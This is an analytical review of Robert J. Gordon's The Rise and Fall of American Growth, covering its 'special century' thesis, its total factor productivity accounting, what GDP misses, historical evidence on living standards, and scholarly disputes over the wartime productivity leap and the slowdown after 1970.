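# Robert J. Gordon's The Rise and Fall of American Growth: its thesis, evidence and forecast

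## The book's thesis and the measures it rests on

Robert J. Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* is an economic history of the United States since the Civil War that also forecasts future growth. Gordon argues that American living standards improved faster from 1870 to 1970, which he calls the "special century", than in any period before or since. He thinks much of that improvement could happen only once, and he expects slower growth through 2040. Princeton University Press published the book in January 2016. It is nearly eight hundred pages long, became a New York Times bestseller and made the shortlist for the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award.

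Gordon is a macroeconomist who has taught at Northwestern University since 1973, and he has spent much of his career on the measurement of prices and productivity. Wellisz (2017), in *Prophet of Pessimism*, traces that interest to his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which he wrote under the growth theorist Robert Solow and which offered a new way of estimating construction costs. A book of 1990, *The Measurement of Durable Goods Prices*, followed from it. There Gordon showed that the standard figures for capital missed improvements in the quality of machines. In the mid-1990s he sat on the Boskin Commission, a panel of five economists whom the Senate asked to examine the consumer price index, the official measure of what households pay for a typical basket of goods. The panel concluded that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points. The idea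 for *Rise and Fall* had a less technical origin: in a Michigan bed-and-breakfast Gordon chanced on a book of photographs of nineteenth-century slum life, Otto Bettmann's *The Good Old Days: They Were Terrible!*

The book has three parts. The first follows daily life from 1870 to 1940, area by area, as new inventions reached American homes and workplaces. In the second, Gordon returns to the same areas between 1940 and 2015 and describes a golden age that gave way to early signs of slowing. The third part, more economics than narrative, covers the sources of faster and slower growth and the outlook. The first part stops at 1940, although the century the book is about ends in 1970. Modica (2017), in *Productivity and progress*, a review from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, explains that the key inventions had mostly spread through society by 1940, while later developments such as commercial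 air travel built on them and kept living standards rising quickly for some decades.

### The argument in outline

Gordon starts from the claim that growth is uneven. In *The end of economic growth* (2016), an edited extract from the book, he cites the historian Angus Maddison's estimate that the western world grew by only 0.06 percent a year between AD 1 and 1820. Gordon thinks most of human history doesn't fit the usual model in modern growth theory, which describes an economy in a "steady state" with a continuous flow of new ideas.

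Gordon argues that growth comes in waves because some inventions matter more than others. A cluster of unusually important ones, the "Great Inventions", arrived in the late nineteenth century, led by electricity and the internal combustion engine. They mattered partly because they had so many uses. Electricity lit houses, ran elevators that allowed cities to grow upward, and powered small motors that replaced human labor in places where a steam boiler would never have fitted. They also mattered because they brought changes that can happen only once. After a country has gone from no cars to nearly universal access to motor transport, further gains can come only from improving the cars.

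Gordon argues that progress since 1970 has been rapid only in entertainment, communication, and the collection and processing of information, to which Americans devoted only about 7 percent of gross domestic product in 2014. Advances in food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions continued but slowed. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, accepts that patenting has increased but argues that the digital revolution has matured, so continuing innovation now adds less to productivity than it did around the turn of the century.

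Gordon's last claim is that four "headwinds" would hold down the growth of a typical income even if innovation kept up its pace. They are rising inequality, slower progress in education, an aging population and growing public debt. Most of them limit how much ordinary households gain from new technology.

Gordon's history of the special century could be right and his forecast still wrong, because the forecast depends on the further premise that no comparable cluster of inventions is on its way. Andrew McAfee, coauthor of *The Second Machine Age* and a leading optimist about digital technology, told Wellisz that Gordon is "absolutely unimpeachable about the past", but that they disagree about the innovations now unfolding.

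Gordon expects living standards to keep rising, but more slowly, so his forecast is less gloomy than it can seem. William Nordhaus, an economist who was Gordon's classmate at MIT, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Gordon "moves up a derivative" by predicting a fall in the growth rate of living standards rather than in their level. In *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Gordon projects that output per hour will be 35 percent higher in 2040 than in 2015, and he expects robotics, artificial intelligence and driverless vehicles to contribute. Even his lowest growth projection, for the disposable income of the median person, is slightly above zero. Some of the publicity was darker. The abstract for the opening chapter, *The Ascent and Descent of Growth* (Gordon, 2016), includes a warning that today's young Americans could be the country's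 first generation to live no better than their parents. This does not follow from the central forecast, though it could well come true for many families if inequality keeps widening.

### Three industrial revolutions

Gordon organizes the history around three waves of invention. Each has two sets of dates, one for the inventions and one for the growth they produced.

| Wave | Main inventions | When they arrived | What growth did |
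|---|---|---|---|
| First | Steam engine, railroads, steamships, mechanized spinning and weaving | 1770–1830 | Slow growth in the century before 1870 |
| Second | Electricity, internal combustion engine, running water and indoor plumbing, telephone, radio, motion pictures, chemicals, antibiotics | 1870–1940 | Fastest growth of output per hour, 1920–1970 |
| Third | Mainframe and personal computers, Internet, mobile phones | Since 1960 | A revival of about a decade, ending in 2004 |

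The boundaries between periods are less exact than they look in a table. *The New Economy in Historic Perspective*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the argument, places five great inventions between 1860 and 1900 and the resulting surge in productivity between 1913 and 1972. The boundaries depend largely on whether one dates an invention by the first working device or by the improvements that made it useful.

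The delay between the two sets of dates is important to the thesis. Productivity grew unusually fast only in the second half of the special century, which Gordon calls a puzzle. He explains it by citing the economic historian Paul David, who counted almost four decades between Thomas Edison's opening of a power plant in Manhattan in 1882 and the productivity surge that came with electric factories in the early 1920s. Engineers needed that time to perfect the machinery, and electricity had to become much cheaper. Cars also took time to spread, and the country had only 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900.

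David compared computers with electricity in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. A few years later they did, but the surge lasted only about eight years, while electricity's lasted for decades. Gordon takes the difference as a sign that electricity was the more important invention. One could object that if a major technology can take forty years to show up in the statistics, a decade of weak figures is poor evidence that no further gains are coming.

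### Output, productivity and the residual

Gordon compares eras using measures built from real gross domestic product (real GDP), the market value of a country's output corrected for price changes. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending in current dollars and dividing by a price index. If spending rises by 5 percent in a year and the index by 3 percent, real GDP has grown by about 2 percent.

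Labor productivity is real output per hour worked. Output per person also depends on how many hours the average person works, so its growth equals the growth of output per hour plus the growth of hours per person. Gordon measures productivity for the whole economy, including government. Nordhaus points out in his review that the more accurate measures usually cover only the business sector, because statisticians measure the output of schools by the teachers they employ rather than by how much students learn. Gordon accepts the less accurate measure because it goes back further.

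Workers can produce more per hour for several reasons. They may be better educated. They may have more equipment and structures to work with, and economists call growth in the amount of capital per hour worked "capital deepening". Whatever growth remains after deducting these two contributions is the growth of total factor productivity, or TFP. In symbols close to plain words:

growth of output per hour = contribution of education + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour) + growth of TFP

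Capital's share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of buildings and machines. It serves as the weight because, in competitive markets, the income from a machine roughly equals what it adds to output. By the same logic, an hour of work by better-educated workers counts as a larger input because they earn more.

For example, suppose output per hour grows by 3 percent a year, capital per hour grows by 2 percent, and capital receives 30 percent of income. Capital deepening then accounts for 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 percentage points, of the growth in output per hour. If rising education adds another 0.4 points, TFP growth is the remainder, 3.0 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.0 percent a year.

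That last figure is a residual, the part of growth that the other two terms don't explain. It includes the effects of new technology, but also those of better management, the movement of workers from less productive industries to more productive ones, and measurement errors. In the invented example, suppose the official figures had missed improvements in the quality of machines, and capital per hour had really grown by 4 percent. Capital deepening would then account for 1.2 points, and estimated TFP growth would drop to 1.4 percent, although nothing about the economy had changed. Gordon studied errors of this kind in his 1990 research.

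In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, a summary for fellow economists, Gordon (2016) calls TFP the best available proxy for innovation and technological change. It may well be, but TFP can also change for other reasons. Nordhaus, who accepts that productivity slowed after 1970, attributes the slowdown to "one thousand cuts", including higher energy prices, heavier regulation and the shift from manufacturing to services, alongside the decline in fundamental inventions. The accounting cannot show which explanation is right. Gordon needs the historical chapters to support his, and in them he tries to show that the later inventions themselves changed less of life.

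### What real GDP misses

Gordon also thinks that real GDP greatly understates how much life improved, for two separate reasons.

One problem lies in the price indexes. Because real output is spending divided by prices, overstating inflation understates growth. The problem is worst when a new product replaces an old one, as Nordhaus illustrates with light bulbs. Lighting a room with 800 lumens (a candle gives about 13) for 50,000 hours would take about 50 incandescent bulbs, at a cost of $50, and 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At ten cents each, the kilowatt-hours cost $300, bringing the total to $350. A single LED bulb lasts the whole 50,000 hours, costs $5 and uses $30 of electricity, for a total of $35, so the price of light has fallen by 90 percent.

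The price index shows no such fall. When the LED comes on the market, statisticians "link" it to the existing series, which means they assume that a dollar buys as much light after the switch as it did before. Only later changes in the LED's price move the index. If a household changes its bulbs and spends the $315 it saves on other things, it has the same light as before and $315 worth of extra goods. But its total spending and the index are unchanged, so its measured real consumption has not grown.

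The same thing happened at each earlier step, from oil lamps to kerosene and from kerosene to the electric bulb, and the errors compounded. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. Spread over nearly two centuries, that is an error of 3 to 4 percent a year. Gordon knew the work well, since it appeared in *The Economics of New Goods*, which he lists in his curriculum vitae among the volumes he edited (Gordon, 2024). Lighting is an extreme case, and one cannot apply its error to the whole economy, but Gordon finds the same mechanism in many of the inventions of the special century.

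The other reason is that GDP records market transactions and so misses many benefits that are never bought or sold. It counts a water company's bills, but not the hours a family no longer spends carrying pails or the typhoid its children no longer catch. Health is the largest omission. In an example from Nordhaus, a population's yearly consumption stays the same while people live twenty years longer, and the usual methods show no rise in its standard of living. GDP also leaves out harms, such as pollution, though Nordhaus calculates that subtracting the damage from American carbon dioxide emissions would lower 2015 output by about 1 percent and would not reduce growth over the preceding decade.

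These gaps support Gordon's thesis only if they were larger before 1970. Correcting an error of constant size would raise estimated growth equally in every period and leave the slowdown after 1970 just as large. Gordon argues that the gaps were larger in the earlier period because its inventions affected more of life and because statisticians have since improved their methods. The consumer price index did not cover cars until the mid-1930s, although the country had by then long had almost as many motor vehicles as households. For computers, statisticians now use "hedonic" indexes, which put a price on features such as speed and memory, so that a faster machine at the same price counts as a price cut.

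The argument is plausible, but Nordhaus's example does not fit it well. The LED bulb is recent, yet by his account the index missed it as completely as it had missed the kerosene lamp. Better methods have evidently narrowed the gap for some goods but not others, and the size of the remaining gap affects how much of the slowdown since 1970 is real.

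## How daily life changed after 1870 and what slowed after 1970

Most of the book, chapters 2 to 15, is a history of how Americans lived. Chapter 2 describes life in 1870. Chapters 3 to 9 cover food and clothing, the home, transport, communication, health, work and insurance up to 1940, and chapters 10 to 15 continue most of these subjects to 2015. If later inventions changed less of life, as Gordon argues, the difference should be visible in kitchens, streets and hospitals.

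### The home

Candles and kerosene lamps lit American homes in 1870, and accidents with the lamps killed thousands of people a year. Households without plumbing carried in their water, along with wood and coal for heating. In a passage that Knowledge at Wharton quotes from the book, Gordon compares a working-class housewife's life to a hired servant's.

Chapter 4 describes how these houses became "networked", Gordon's word for being connected to electricity, water, sewers and the telephone. Electric light reached the cities in the 1880s, and by the early 1920s about half of urban homes had electricity. Dormois (2017), in *The End of Modern Economic Growth as We Know It*, stresses that this private comfort depended on collective investment, since no family could build its own sewer system or power grid. Gordon points out that houses stayed connected during the Great Depression, and that electric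 refrigerators and washing machines spread quickly in the 1930s.

By 1940, electric light had reached 79 percent of households, running water 74 percent and electric refrigerators 44 percent. By 1970 all three figures were close to 100 percent. Gordon bases much of his argument on this pattern. The share of homes with running water could grow by only about a third after 1940, from 74 to 100 percent, and hardly at all after 1970. Later improvements had to come from making bathrooms better, which matters less than getting a bathroom in the first place.

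The claim that the change was mostly over by 1940 fits light and water well, but appliances and heating less well. More than half of households still had no electric refrigerator in 1940. By the late 1950s, about 75 percent had a washing machine and 65 percent had central heat, according to Gordon's figures as the blog *Farmstead Economics* reports them. Air conditioning came later still. But the main changes were complete by 1970, and chapter 10 describes much less change in the decades that follow. Dormois cites the economist Paul Krugman's "kitchen test", which holds that a 1950s kitchen has more in common with a kitchen today than with one from the start of the twentieth century.

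### Food and clothing

Chapter 3 covers 1870 to 1940, when canning, food processing and refrigeration gave Americans a far more varied diet. The number of chain food stores quadrupled in the 1920s, though customers still waited in line while a clerk fetched goods from the shelves. Self-service spread mostly after 1930 and allowed a store to run with half the staff or fewer. Over the whole period, factories also took over the clothes-making that women had done at home, which freed some women for paid work.

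Chapter 10 describes a slower transformation after 1940, but the price of clothing is an exception. The Cato Institute's *Great Data, Disappointing Economics*, a review that praises the book's history but disputes its economics, cites Gordon's finding that clothing prices fell by 0.6 percent a year from 1940 to 1980 and by 2.6 percent a year from 1980 to 2013. Imports caused the faster fall, and the American clothing industry lost 650,000 jobs between 1997 and 2007. Cheaper clothing doesn't count against Gordon's claim about invention, since it came mainly from trade, but it does show that living standards can improve in ways his list of inventions would miss.

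### Transport

In 1870, horses moved people and goods around cities. Gordon writes in chapter 5 that they ate a quarter of the country's grain and that a manure heap on Liberty Street in New York once stood seven feet high. Electric streetcars and then motor vehicles replaced the horses. The car changed the countryside at least as much as the city. Within fifteen years, American farms acquired more than 4 million cars, 450,000 tractors and 370,000 trucks, and by 1926, 93 percent of Iowa farmers owned a car, a higher rate than in the cities.

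The car is the clearest example of Gordon's pattern. It first let families who had depended on a horse or a railroad timetable travel when and where they liked. Cars also improved quickly and fell in price between 1906 and 1940, and Gordon considers the 1940 Chevrolet Master 85 the first modern car. The interstate highways, built mostly between 1958 and 1972, then made long trips faster. Cars have since become cleaner and improved in other ways, but people use them for much the same journeys as before.

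Air travel went through the same stages in less time. Pilots first crossed the United States without stopping in 1923, and passenger jets entered service in the 1950s. Modica points out that consumers have not been able to travel long distances any faster since then. Chapter 11 covers this period, and the lack of any increase in speed is among the strongest evidence in the second half of the book. But a jet flight was a luxury in the 1950s, and far more Americans fly now. Air travel therefore kept improving long after 1970 if it is judged by the share of people who use it, the measure Gordon applies to running water.

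### Communication and entertainment

In 1870 the telegraph was the only fast way to send a message over a long distance, and people could only hear music live. Chapter 6 covers the telephone, the phonograph, motion pictures and radio. By 1940, 80 percent of households owned a radio. Television, covered in chapter 12, spread in the following decades.

The telephone was slower to change. A three-minute call from New York to London cost $18.50 in 1940 ($312 in 2017 dollars, by Dormois's conversion). Gordon attributes much of this slow progress to AT&T's monopoly, which lasted from 1912 to 1983. It left much room for later improvement. Chapters 12 and 13 cover what followed, from mainframe computers to the smartphone, and Gordon accepts that progress in this area did not slow.

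Greenstein, reviewing the book for *Harvard Magazine*, thinks Gordon gives mobile phones too little credit and wanted more on the value of mobility, since a phone that goes everywhere with its owner differs from one on a kitchen wall. The objection has some force, because mobile phones went from almost no owners to almost universal use after 1980 and so pass the same test as electric light. Gordon can therefore claim only that such transitions became rarer after 1970 and that most of the later ones occurred in a single area of life. The other chapters largely support that claim.

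### Work and risk

Farmers made up 46 percent of the workforce in 1870 and 1.1 percent in 2009. The average manufacturing workweek was a little over 60 hours in the late nineteenth century. It fell below 50 after the First World War and below 40 after the Second, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth*, a long summary of the book. Children went to high school instead of to work. Gordon argues in chapters 8 and 15 that no change after 1940 helped working men as much as shorter hours, better machinery and the move from farm to city, or helped housewives as much as no longer having to haul water and fuel.

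Gordon's own figures on job quality don't fit this timing very well. He sorts occupations by how unpleasant they were and compares the number of disagreeable jobs with the number of "non-routine cognitive" ones, which call for judgment. There were 7.9 disagreeable jobs for each cognitive one in 1870, 2.1 in 1940 and 0.1 in 2010. The ratio fell by about three quarters in the first seventy years and by about 95% in the next seventy. This ratio can exaggerate late changes, because it keeps dropping steeply as the last few disagreeable jobs disappear. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these figures that the change was mostly complete by 1940, and Dormois also places the most spectacular gains in working conditions after that date.

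Chapter 9 covers consumer credit, insurance and government protection against misfortune. Between 1910 and 1920, 44 of the 48 states made employers pay for insurance against injuries at work. Gordon regards Social Security, the public pension system that Congress created in 1935, as the most important change for older people. These measures made household life less precarious, a benefit that measured income does not include.

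### Health

Chapters 7 and 14 contain the most important evidence in the historical part of the book. Gordon says that a newborn could expect to live to 45 at the start of the special century and to 72 at its end. He also reports that the share of babies who died before their first birthday fell from 22 percent in 1890 to less than 1 percent "after 1950".

Gordon reports 215 infant deaths per 1,000 births in 1880 and 27 in 1950, so the rate was still 2.7 percent in 1950 and fell below 1 percent only later. Many births before 1950 also went unregistered, which makes the early death rates look somewhat higher than they were. Even so, most of the improvement came before 1950. For every 1,000 births, 188 more babies survived in 1950 than in 1880, while the gain over the next sixty years was only 21.

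Those two numbers also show how an "only once" gain works. The proportional decline in infant mortality barely slowed, from about 2.9 percent a year between 1880 and 1950 to about 2.5 percent a year between 1950 and 2010. But once most babies survive, the same proportional improvement saves far fewer lives, so medicine can advance at nearly its old pace and still add much less to life expectancy.

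The pattern is less clear for life expectancy. A table by Steckel, an economic historian at Ohio State University, lists life expectancy by decade, so the average gain per year can be calculated.

| Period | Life expectancy at start | At end | Years gained per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1890 | 44.0 | 45.2 | 0.06 |
| 1890–1950 | 45.2 | 68.2 | 0.38 |
| 1950–1970 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 0.13 |
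| 1970–1998 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 0.21 |

Americans' health improved most between 1890 and 1950. It barely improved in the first two decades of Gordon's "special century" (1870–1970), and life expectancy dipped to 39.4 years in 1880. The average height of American-born men also fell by almost two inches between 1830 and 1890, for reasons historians don't fully understand. Health gains slowed around 1950, two decades before productivity growth did, and life expectancy rose faster after 1970 than in the previous twenty years. Gordon is right that no later period has matched the first half of the twentieth century, but 1970 was not a turning point for health.

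The Cato Institute's reviewer and Greenstein both think Gordon undervalues recent medicine. Chapter 14 describes a shift from curing infections, which often killed the young, to managing chronic diseases, which mostly affect the old. Treating chronic diseases adds fewer years of life, though it can make life much better. The Cato review gives the example of knee replacement, which its author could not have had in 1970. Life expectancy does not rise when a person who would have lived to 80 anyway can walk without pain.

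It is harder to settle why health improved so much before 1950. Gordon attributes most of the improvement to changes in the environment, above all clean running water and sewers, and also to better food and the disappearance of horses from the streets. Doctors in 1870 could do little for their patients, and Dormois takes the book to show that hospital medicine accompanied the fall in deaths rather than causing it. Much of the fall came before antibiotics, which is consistent with that reading. Infectious diseases caused 37 percent of deaths in 1900 and 5 percent in 1955, although sulfa drugs and penicillin had arrived by the end of that period and must have contributed to the decline.

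Nordhaus finds some of Gordon's views on the sources of better health "not persuasive", but accepts his conclusion about how much it mattered. Historians have long disagreed about the causes. In *Nutrition and the Decline in Mortality since 1700*, Fogel discusses the British researcher Thomas McKeown, who argued that medicine had little effect on death rates before the twentieth century and that people lived longer chiefly because they ate better. The dispute matters for Gordon's thesis about invention. If the gains came from waterworks, diet and the germ theory of disease, they still happened only once, but electricity and the internal combustion engine had less to do with them.

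### Putting a price on longer lives and shorter hours

The historical chapters show how many parts of life changed and roughly when. These changes cannot be combined into a growth rate, because a flush toilet, a radio and an extra year of life have no common unit. The impression the chapters leave also depends on which examples Gordon chose. Greenstein observes that no clear boundary separates the "greatest hits" that Gordon discusses from the innovations he leaves out.

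In *Exploring the Numbers*, a short paper on the book's main claims, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2016) estimated the money value of two of the gains that GDP leaves out and added them to GDP. To value longer lives, he adapted a method from Nordhaus. He averaged the death rates at each age, weighted by the number of people of that age, and multiplied the fall in that average by the value of a statistical life. This value is the total that a large group of people would pay for a small cut in risk that would, on average, prevent one death among them. Crafts set it at 178.8 times GDP per person, which came to $9.2 million in 2012.

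In a hypothetical case where the average death rate falls by 5 per 1,000 over thirty years, the gain is worth 0.005 × 178.8, or about 0.89 of a year's GDP per person. Adding this to the final year's GDP per person raises it by 89 percent, which amounts to a little over 2 percentage points of extra growth a year. If ordinary income had grown by 1 percent a year, the adjustment would triple its growth rate.

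Crafts values shorter hours by the wages that people gave up. He multiplies the fall in hours of paid work per person by 70 percent of GDP per hour, because labor receives about 70 percent of national income. He assumes that an hour of leisure did not become more enjoyable, which is conservative for a period that brought radio and the movies. But hours of paid work per person also fall when more people study or retire, and not all of that time is leisure.

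Gordon reports that allowing for lower mortality roughly triples the growth of GDP per person in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950. Shorter hours add more in the later period. Crafts finds that falling mortality had its largest effect between 1929 and 1950. An earlier calculation by Nordhaus, which Gordon uses in the book, raised growth for the first half of the century from 2.05 to 4.2 percent a year. Scientia's *Health and Wealth in the 20th Century* describes similar work on Britain, which found that welfare grew almost three times as fast as income between 1913 and 1950, when life expectancy rose by 16 years and people worked almost 200 fewer hours a year. That calculation also counts the fall in inequality, so it matches Crafts's results only approximately.

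The reliability of these figures depends mainly on the value placed on a life. Crafts takes that value, as a multiple of income, from recent American research and applies the same multiple to 1900. If people in 1900, who were much poorer, would have spent a smaller share of their income on safety, the early gains were worth less than he estimates. The method also gives an infant's death the same value as an old person's, though the infant loses many more years. Even so, halving the multiple in the invented case would leave about 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is more than the ordinary growth of income.

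Murphy and Topel, in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, show that an improvement in health is worth more when people are richer and already healthier, so a smaller gain in years after 1970 can still be worth a great deal in dollars. But growth rates measure gains relative to income, and on that basis Crafts's results support Gordon's claim that GDP missed more before 1970 than after, mostly because of the years before 1950. Life expectancy rose slowly between 1950 and 1970, so for those decades Gordon has to rely more on ordinary output and the spread of household goods.

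### Those who gained late

National averages hide large differences in when living conditions improved. In the late 1950s, about 90 percent of households had running water and an indoor toilet, and nearly all the homes without them were in the rural South. Many remote farms elsewhere had relied on wells and outhouses until at least mid-century. Dormois notes that ethnic minorities waited longer than other Americans for the modern home and that the first waves of modernization bypassed many Black people in the Deep South, a subject to which Gordon gives some attention. The gap between white and nonwhite infant mortality narrowed and widened over the twentieth century but never closed.

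Poorer Americans did share in the improvement in health. Fogel, in *The Conquest of High Mortality and Hunger in Europe and America*, dates the great gains of the lower classes to 1890–1955, close to the dates in Steckel's table for the whole population. Poorer Americans waited longer for plumbing and electricity, which helps to explain why living standards kept rising quickly after 1940. A Southern farm family that got its first tap in 1955, for example, experienced the revolution in the home during the period that Gordon describes as evolution.

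Women's work fits Gordon's dates less well. Running water and appliances reduced the hours of housework, but women still did most of it, and Gordon writes that until the 1970s those with paid jobs were confined to "female occupations". The opening of other careers greatly changed daily life for half the population, and much of that change came after 1970.

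## Productivity growth before and after 1970

Gordon finds that output per hour in the economy as a whole grew 1.50 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014.

A gap of about one percentage point in annual growth compounds into a large difference over decades. Output per hour multiplies by about 4.0 in fifty years at 2.82 percent a year, compared with 2.2 at 1.62 percent. If the faster rate had continued after 1970, an hour of work in 2014 would have produced about two thirds more than it did.

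Rising education and capital deepening each contributed about the same amount to productivity growth in each period. Nearly all of the difference between periods therefore comes from total factor productivity (TFP), Gordon's proxy for innovation, which grew almost three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as before or after. In *The Current Growth Slowdown from the Perspective of the Special Century*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Gordon (2016) calculates that 70 percent of TFP growth since 1890 came in those five decades, which make up about 40 percent of the years.

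### The slow first half of the special century

These figures create a problem for the book's central idea, because the special century begins in 1870 but measured TFP grew no faster before 1920 than it has since 1970. Output per hour grew only slightly faster in 1870–1920 than after 1970, at 1.8 percent a year compared with 1.7 percent, according to the extract from Gordon's book.

In the late 1990s, Gordon suggested in *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870: One Big Wave?* that slow growth in both the late nineteenth century and his own time might be normal, leaving economists to explain the wave of faster growth in between. He claims more in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, where he extends the exceptional period back by half a century.

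Gordon gives two answers. One is that inventions took time to come into use. Paul David measured this delay for electricity, and it also occurred with cars. The other is that real GDP left out more of the improvement in living standards before 1970 than after.

The delay allows Gordon to credit the Great Inventions of the 1870s and 1880s with the growth of the 1920s and later. But it also implies that the economy had not yet gained much from them before 1920. If living standards rose unusually fast in those early decades, the evidence has to come from the unmeasured gains.

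The evidence for gains outside GDP is good from about 1890, since Crafts's allowance for falling mortality roughly triples the growth of income per person in the early twentieth century. The evidence is much weaker for 1870 to 1890, because life expectancy barely rose and few homes yet had electricity or running water. The allowance for mortality adds most to growth from 1929 to 1950, so it does not change when growth peaked. Ordinary productivity figures can support the case that the half century after 1920 was special, but extending that period back to 1890 depends on gains outside GDP. The year 1870 makes more sense as the date when the inventions began to arrive than as the date when growth took off.

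### The Great Leap Forward

Within the half century of fast growth, Gordon finds that TFP grew fastest between about 1928 and 1950, a period he calls the Great Leap Forward. The timing is surprising because the period includes the Great Depression and the Second World War, both of which Gordon thinks helped cause the boom.

In the 1930s, New Deal laws strengthened labor unions, which won higher wages and, by the end of the decade, the eight-hour day and the forty-hour week. This made labor more expensive and gave employers a reason to get more from each hour of it. During World War II, factories had to produce as much as they could with scarce workers and materials, and they found better methods through repetition, which economists call "learning by doing". The usual example is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that took less labor to build as shipyards completed more of them. The government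 also paid for new factories, and the number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945. Gordon argues that firms applied the lessons of the war to civilian goods afterwards, because people do not forget the technical advances they have made.

Crafts agrees that TFP growth peaked in the second and third quarters of the twentieth century, but finds the claim that the war set off a leap in the 1940s "not persuasive". He points out that publications on new technology, private research spending and investment in highways all fell during the war, and that government regulation grew explosively in the 1930s and 1940s. He and his coauthors also attribute part of the growth of 1941–1947 to better education rather than TFP.

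Gordon welcomed the work on education but stood by his explanation. He replied that although private investment had almost stopped, government-financed manufacturing capacity had jumped, and the new machine tools had more modern designs than the old ones. This answers the objection about investment but leaves open whether what people learned in war plants was useful in peacetime.

The economic historian Alexander Field, who had earlier applied the phrase "great leap forward" to the 1930s, argues that most wartime learning did not last. If it had, it should show up in manufacturing productivity after the war. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018) compares 1941, before full mobilization, with 1948, after the return to a peacetime economy, and calculates that total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing fell by 0.55 percent a year. *The decline of US manufacturing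 productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) revises the fall to 1.4 percent a year and puts the drop during the war itself at 5.1 percent a year.

Field argues that wartime factories became good at making things that nobody ordered after 1945. For example, builders who could not get structural steel designed roof supports of kiln-dried wood, which were no longer needed once steel was available again. Car makers had stopped making cars, so they learned nothing about making them better. The productivity gains of 1941–1948 came mainly from shops, wholesalers, railroads and utilities, which had received little new capital during the war. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, finds the argument persuasive, though surprising to anyone taught the story of a production miracle.

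Field also disagrees with Gordon about whether TFP grew faster in the 1930s or the 1940s. The table gives their estimates of annual TFP growth in percent. Gordon's are for those two decades, and Field's are for 1929–1941 and 1941–1948.

| Estimate | Depression years | War years and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Field, unadjusted | 2.80 | 2.63 |
| Field, adjusted for unemployment | 3.29 | 1.80 |
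| Field, also using Gordon's figures for capital | 2.81 | 1.69 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of dates. The economy was still depressed in 1940, and measured TFP is low in a slump because idle machines still count as capital. Splitting the data at 1940 therefore makes growth look too slow in the 1930s and too fast in the 1940s. Even in 1941 unemployment was 9.9 percent, against 3.8 percent in 1948. Using more than a century of data, Field estimates that each point of unemployment lowers TFP by about 1 percent, so TFP in 1941 would have been about 6 percent higher with the unemployment rate of 1948. Adjusting for this raises growth by about half a point a year over the twelve years to 1941 and lowers it by about 0.8 points a year over the next seven.

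The adjustment is large, and a rule estimated from ordinary recessions may not hold for 1941. But even without the adjustment, the Depression years come out slightly ahead. Gordon has also changed his dating of the peak. According to Field, in the 1990s he placed it in 1928–1950, around 2000 he moved it to 1950–1964 after changing his estimates of labor and capital, and in the book he returned to the earlier dates.

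In his review for The New York Review of Books, Nordhaus built an alternative TFP series from John Kendrick's older estimates for the private economy and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for private business. The great leap isn't apparent in that series, probably in part because Kendrick's data are old. Gordon uses modern national accounts, and according to Field, the modern method of calculating output gives higher growth in both the 1930s and the 1940s. Gordon's and Nordhaus's series both show annual growth about 0.6 percentage points lower in 1970–2014 than in 1890–1970. In Nordhaus's, it falls from about 1.7 to 1.0 percent, which differs slightly from 0.6 points because of rounding.

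The slowdown after 1970 therefore does not depend on who is right about the war, but the dispute does affect how much credit the Great Inventions deserve. If union wages and government factories produced the fastest growth of the century, then policy and emergency played a large part, and the timing owed less to electricity and engines than the rest of the book implies. Gordon can reply that depression and war pushed firms to exploit inventions they already had, and that may well be right. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, estimated TFP for 38 industries between 1899 and 1941 and found that growth was slower than Kendrick had estimated and spread widely across the economy. A technology with as many uses as electricity could produce that pattern, but so could a country that was good at innovating in many unrelated fields.

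### Slowdown, revival and relapse

Gordon identifies one decade of fast productivity growth since 1970. Output per hour rose by 2.26 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, compared with an average of 1.38 percent over the rest of the period. Elsewhere he dates the revival from 1996. *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (Gordon 2018) dates it from 1996 to 2006 and compares the United States with other rich economies.

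| Growth of output per hour, percent a year | 1950–1970 | 1970–1996 | 1996–2006 | 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.61 | 1.50 | 2.38 | 0.93 |
| Western Europe | 4.76 | 2.73 | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore | 6.71 | 3.47 | 2.47 | 1.45 |

American households felt the first slowdown less than these figures suggest because women were moving into paid work, which raised hours per person after decades of decline. Output per person grew by 1.75 percent a year from 1970 to 2006, down from 2.46 percent in the previous half century. From 2006 to 2016, as more people retired and fewer men of working age were in the labor force, it grew by 0.35 percent a year.

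Gordon attributes the revival to computers and the relapse to the completion of the changes they made possible. He describes these changes in his London lecture. Offices in 1970 used mechanical calculators and filing cabinets, and secretaries retyped whole pages to correct mistakes. Memory typewriters and electronic calculators arrived during the 1970s, and personal computers with word processors and spreadsheets in the 1980s. Then came e-mail, and in the late 1990s the web, search engines and online shopping. Flat screens and airport check-in kiosks followed between 2000 and 2005, by which time, Gordon says, the revolution in business practices was "almost over".

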